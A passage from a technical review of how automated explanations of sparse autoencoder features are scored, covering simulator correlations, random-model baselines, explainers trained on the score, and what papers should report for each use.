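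The study also kept the same simulator, Gemini Flash, throughout. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a new way of training SAEs, scored the same features with both GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, using a test in which the model predicts whether a feature fires. For each SAE method, the two sets of scores had a correlation between 0.81 and 0.94, and the paper concludes that the rankings are consistent across judges. But the correlations would be the same if GPT-5 had scored every feature 0.1 higher, and a shift like that would mislead a reader comparing averages from two papers with different judges. The paper should therefore have reported the mean difference as well.

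### What random features score

A mean simulation score of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing what a meaningless feature would score. The JumpReLU team explained features from an SAE with random weights, which amounts to projecting the model's activations onto random directions and zeroing the low values. The correlations were markedly lower than for trained SAEs, but their mean was clearly above zero.

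There are at least two possible reasons. The team tested explanations on the same texts the explainer had seen, so an explanation could score well by listing words from them. A random direction can also respond consistently to something simple, such as one common word, because the model's internal representation of a word is partly the same wherever it occurs. An explanation that names that word is then correct.

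In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found much smaller gaps between trained and random features. They randomized the weights of the language model itself, then trained an SAE on its activations as usual. They did this for Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and scored 100 features per SAE, mainly by fuzzing. In the larger models, features from randomized and trained networks had similar scores. When the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, scores fell close to chance, so the test could detect features with no pattern at all.

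The randomized models' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens. Unlike the trained models' features, they did not become more abstract in later layers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) left the language model unchanged and froze parts of the SAE at random values. Most of these SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. Even when the frozen part was the encoder, which determines when each feature fires, about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

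These results show that a high average score is weak evidence that an SAE has found concepts the model learned, which is often what researchers want the score to show. The results are not evidence that the explanations were unfaithful, because "the token 'of'" may be a perfect explanation of a feature in a random network.

Testing a random SAE or a randomized model shows how much of a score doesn't depend on training. Giving the simulator another feature's explanation, as Huang and colleagues did for OpenAI's neurons, shows how much of the score doesn't depend on the explanation. The score of a perfect on/off predictor can serve as a high benchmark.

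### Explainers trained on the simulation score

When researchers train or select explainers by a score, faults that the score doesn't measure can spread to every explanation. Li and colleagues use the correlation within each text, averaged over texts, as their target. The predictions can therefore have the wrong level and scale, by different amounts in each text, without lowering the score.

Suppose a feature fires at 6 on "bank" in financial texts and at 1 on "bank" in texts about rivers. A test uses ten texts of each kind, each with 50 tokens and one "bank". Three explanations compete, and the simulator follows each one perfectly:

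| Explanation | Average r within texts | Pooled r |
|---|---|---|
| "Bank", strongly in financial texts and weakly in river texts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Bank" | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| "Bank", strongly in river texts and weakly in financial texts | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Training an explainer on the within-text average would not favor the correct explanation over the reversed one. Pooling the tokens fixes the problem in this example. It also counts false alarms on texts where the feature never fires, which the within-text average can't score.

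Li and colleagues trained their explainers on Neuronpedia's existing labels rather than on explanations found by maximizing this average, so training didn't directly reward these faults. But the simulator was also trained on Neuronpedia's labels, so the explainers may have scored slightly higher than the labels either because their explanations were better or because their wording suited this simulator.

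Choi and colleagues used pooled correlation to select descriptions. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring candidate for each neuron. The fine-tuned model wrote 25 candidates each for the positive and negative activations of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the highest-scoring ones went into a public database. On 100 neurons, these descriptions had an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's, although the expert could also revise descriptions to raise the score.

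The simulator in this system was a fine-tuned model too, and its final version was trained on the descriptions that an earlier version had ranked highest. Choi and colleagues warn that such a simulator may give high scores to patterns that people can't interpret, so they repeated the comparison with a larger Llama model that had no such training. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, but the automated descriptions kept about the same proportional lead, which doesn't seem to come from such patterns.

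That check replaced the simulator but kept the metric and the top-and-random sampling, so it could easily miss descriptions that are too broad or that leave out a feature's weaker activations. When Choi and colleagues tried using the database, they concluded that precise descriptions and a precision-based score were important, because someone steering a model needs to know in which related contexts a neuron is not relevant.

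*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rewards explanations for activating the feature, and this reward has different gaps. A language model writes several texts that match an explanation, and the explanation's score is the highest activation any of them produces. The explainer then learns to prefer high-scoring explanations to plausible ones with lower scores. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, Neuronpedia's explanation was about coding syntax and web development, and the example text based on it gave an activation of 0. SAEExplainer's explanation named the Dart programming language and several of its libraries, and the text based on it reached 135.5.

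Because only the best text counts, an explanation's score doesn't fall if the other texts fail to activate the feature, or if it describes a single strong trigger and omits the rest. In the same model, the explainer from He and colleagues beat the best alternative on a test similar to its reward, by 46.1 to 40.0 in one layer and 54.5 to 49.4 in another. On a separate score for how well explanations identify activating inputs, it scored about the same in the first layer (77.3 against 77.0) and slightly lower in the second (84.3 against 86.3). It led on both scores in the other two models, so the reward produced better explanations in most of the tests.

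*SAGE* (2025) instead uses an agent that proposes several explanations of a feature, tests them on the SAE and uses the feedback to revise them, so it can look for more than one trigger. Whatever the reward, researchers need to evaluate the finished explanations with a metric that wasn't used to select them, on texts chosen in a different way.

### What to report for each use

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist for papers that report explanation scores. It includes the text collection, the number of activating texts and how the researchers selected them, the number of random draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. They suggest treating an ICC below 0.5, or an overlap between top features of less than twice the chance level, as a warning. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using randomized models as baselines.

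The checklist omits four details that affect correlation in particular: the simulator, the number of silent texts, whether r comes from pooled tokens or an average over texts, and how many features had no score. When van der Ben and colleagues required ten activating texts per feature on Apertus, they lost 51% of the features, and rare features are the most likely to be excluded this way.

What else to report depends on how people will use the explanations. Correlation and AUPRC are both reasonable headline metrics for labelling and searching features. Both did well in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests on neurons with known functions. Either metric needs a uniform sample of ordinary text, or a sample reweighted to match one.

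To decide whether a feature was active, people need precision and recall at a stated threshold. There are two thresholds to state, one for the real activation and one for the prediction. Precision also depends on how common the feature is. If an explanation has a recall of q and a false-alarm rate of f on silent texts, and the feature is active on a share p of texts, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{q\,p}{q\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

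With q = 0.9 and f = 0.01, precision is 99% on a test with equal numbers of active and silent texts. If the feature is active in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary texts, precision on ordinary text is 8%. A paper that reports only a balanced test should at least give p, the fraction of ordinary texts on which the feature is active, so that readers can calculate the second figure from the first. The estimate of f will be rough if the test had few silent texts.

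When predictions will replace real activations, the main number to report is R² on new texts. Researchers should first convert the simulator's ratings to activations using a line fitted on other texts, then compute R² without further adjustment. They can then refit the line on the new texts and compute R² again. The increase shows how much of the error came from wrong levels and scale, and the refitted slope and intercept show which way the predictions were wrong. Researchers should also report how the replacement affects the model's output, alongside the effect of removing the feature. If they plan to replace many features, they need to test replacing them together, because Paulo and Belrose's attempt to rewrite a layer failed due to false alarms that look harmless when features are considered one at a time.

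| Use | What to report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All | Text collection, selection of activating texts, number of draws, explainer, a stability measure | Published checklist (van der Ben and colleagues) |
| All | Score of features from a randomized model | Published recommendation (Heap and colleagues) |
| All | Simulator, selection and weighting of silent texts, pooling or averaging, number of undefined scores | Follows from how r is calculated |
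| All | Correlation on active tokens alone, and the score of a perfect on/off predictor | Follows from the sparsity of activations |
| All | Interval calculated over repeated draws | Follows from the shifts between draws |
| Labelling and search | Correlation or AUPRC on a uniform or reweighted sample | Follows from published tests of metrics |
| Deciding whether a feature is active | Precision and recall, both thresholds, share of active texts | Follows from the use |
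| Replacing activations | R² before and after refitting, slope, intercept, effect on the output | Follows from the use and the algebra of squared error |

The made-up simulator with 20 hits, ten misses and ten false alarms among 1,000 tokens has a correlation of 0.66, which may be good enough for finding the feature in a database. But its precision and recall are both 0.67, which would be poor for telling when the feature fires. For replacing activations, its R² is 0.31 as the predictions stand and 0.43 after refitting. The feature always fires at the same strength, so a perfect on/off predictor would have an R² of 1.00, and all of the shortfall comes from mistakes about when the feature fires.

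If the researcher has already simulated a suitable sample of text, only the baselines, the repeated draws and the output test require further calls to a language model. The repeated draws are practical, at least for tests as small as van der Ben and colleagues'. Their five draws on Pythia, with all four scores, took 5,970 calls and about six hours.
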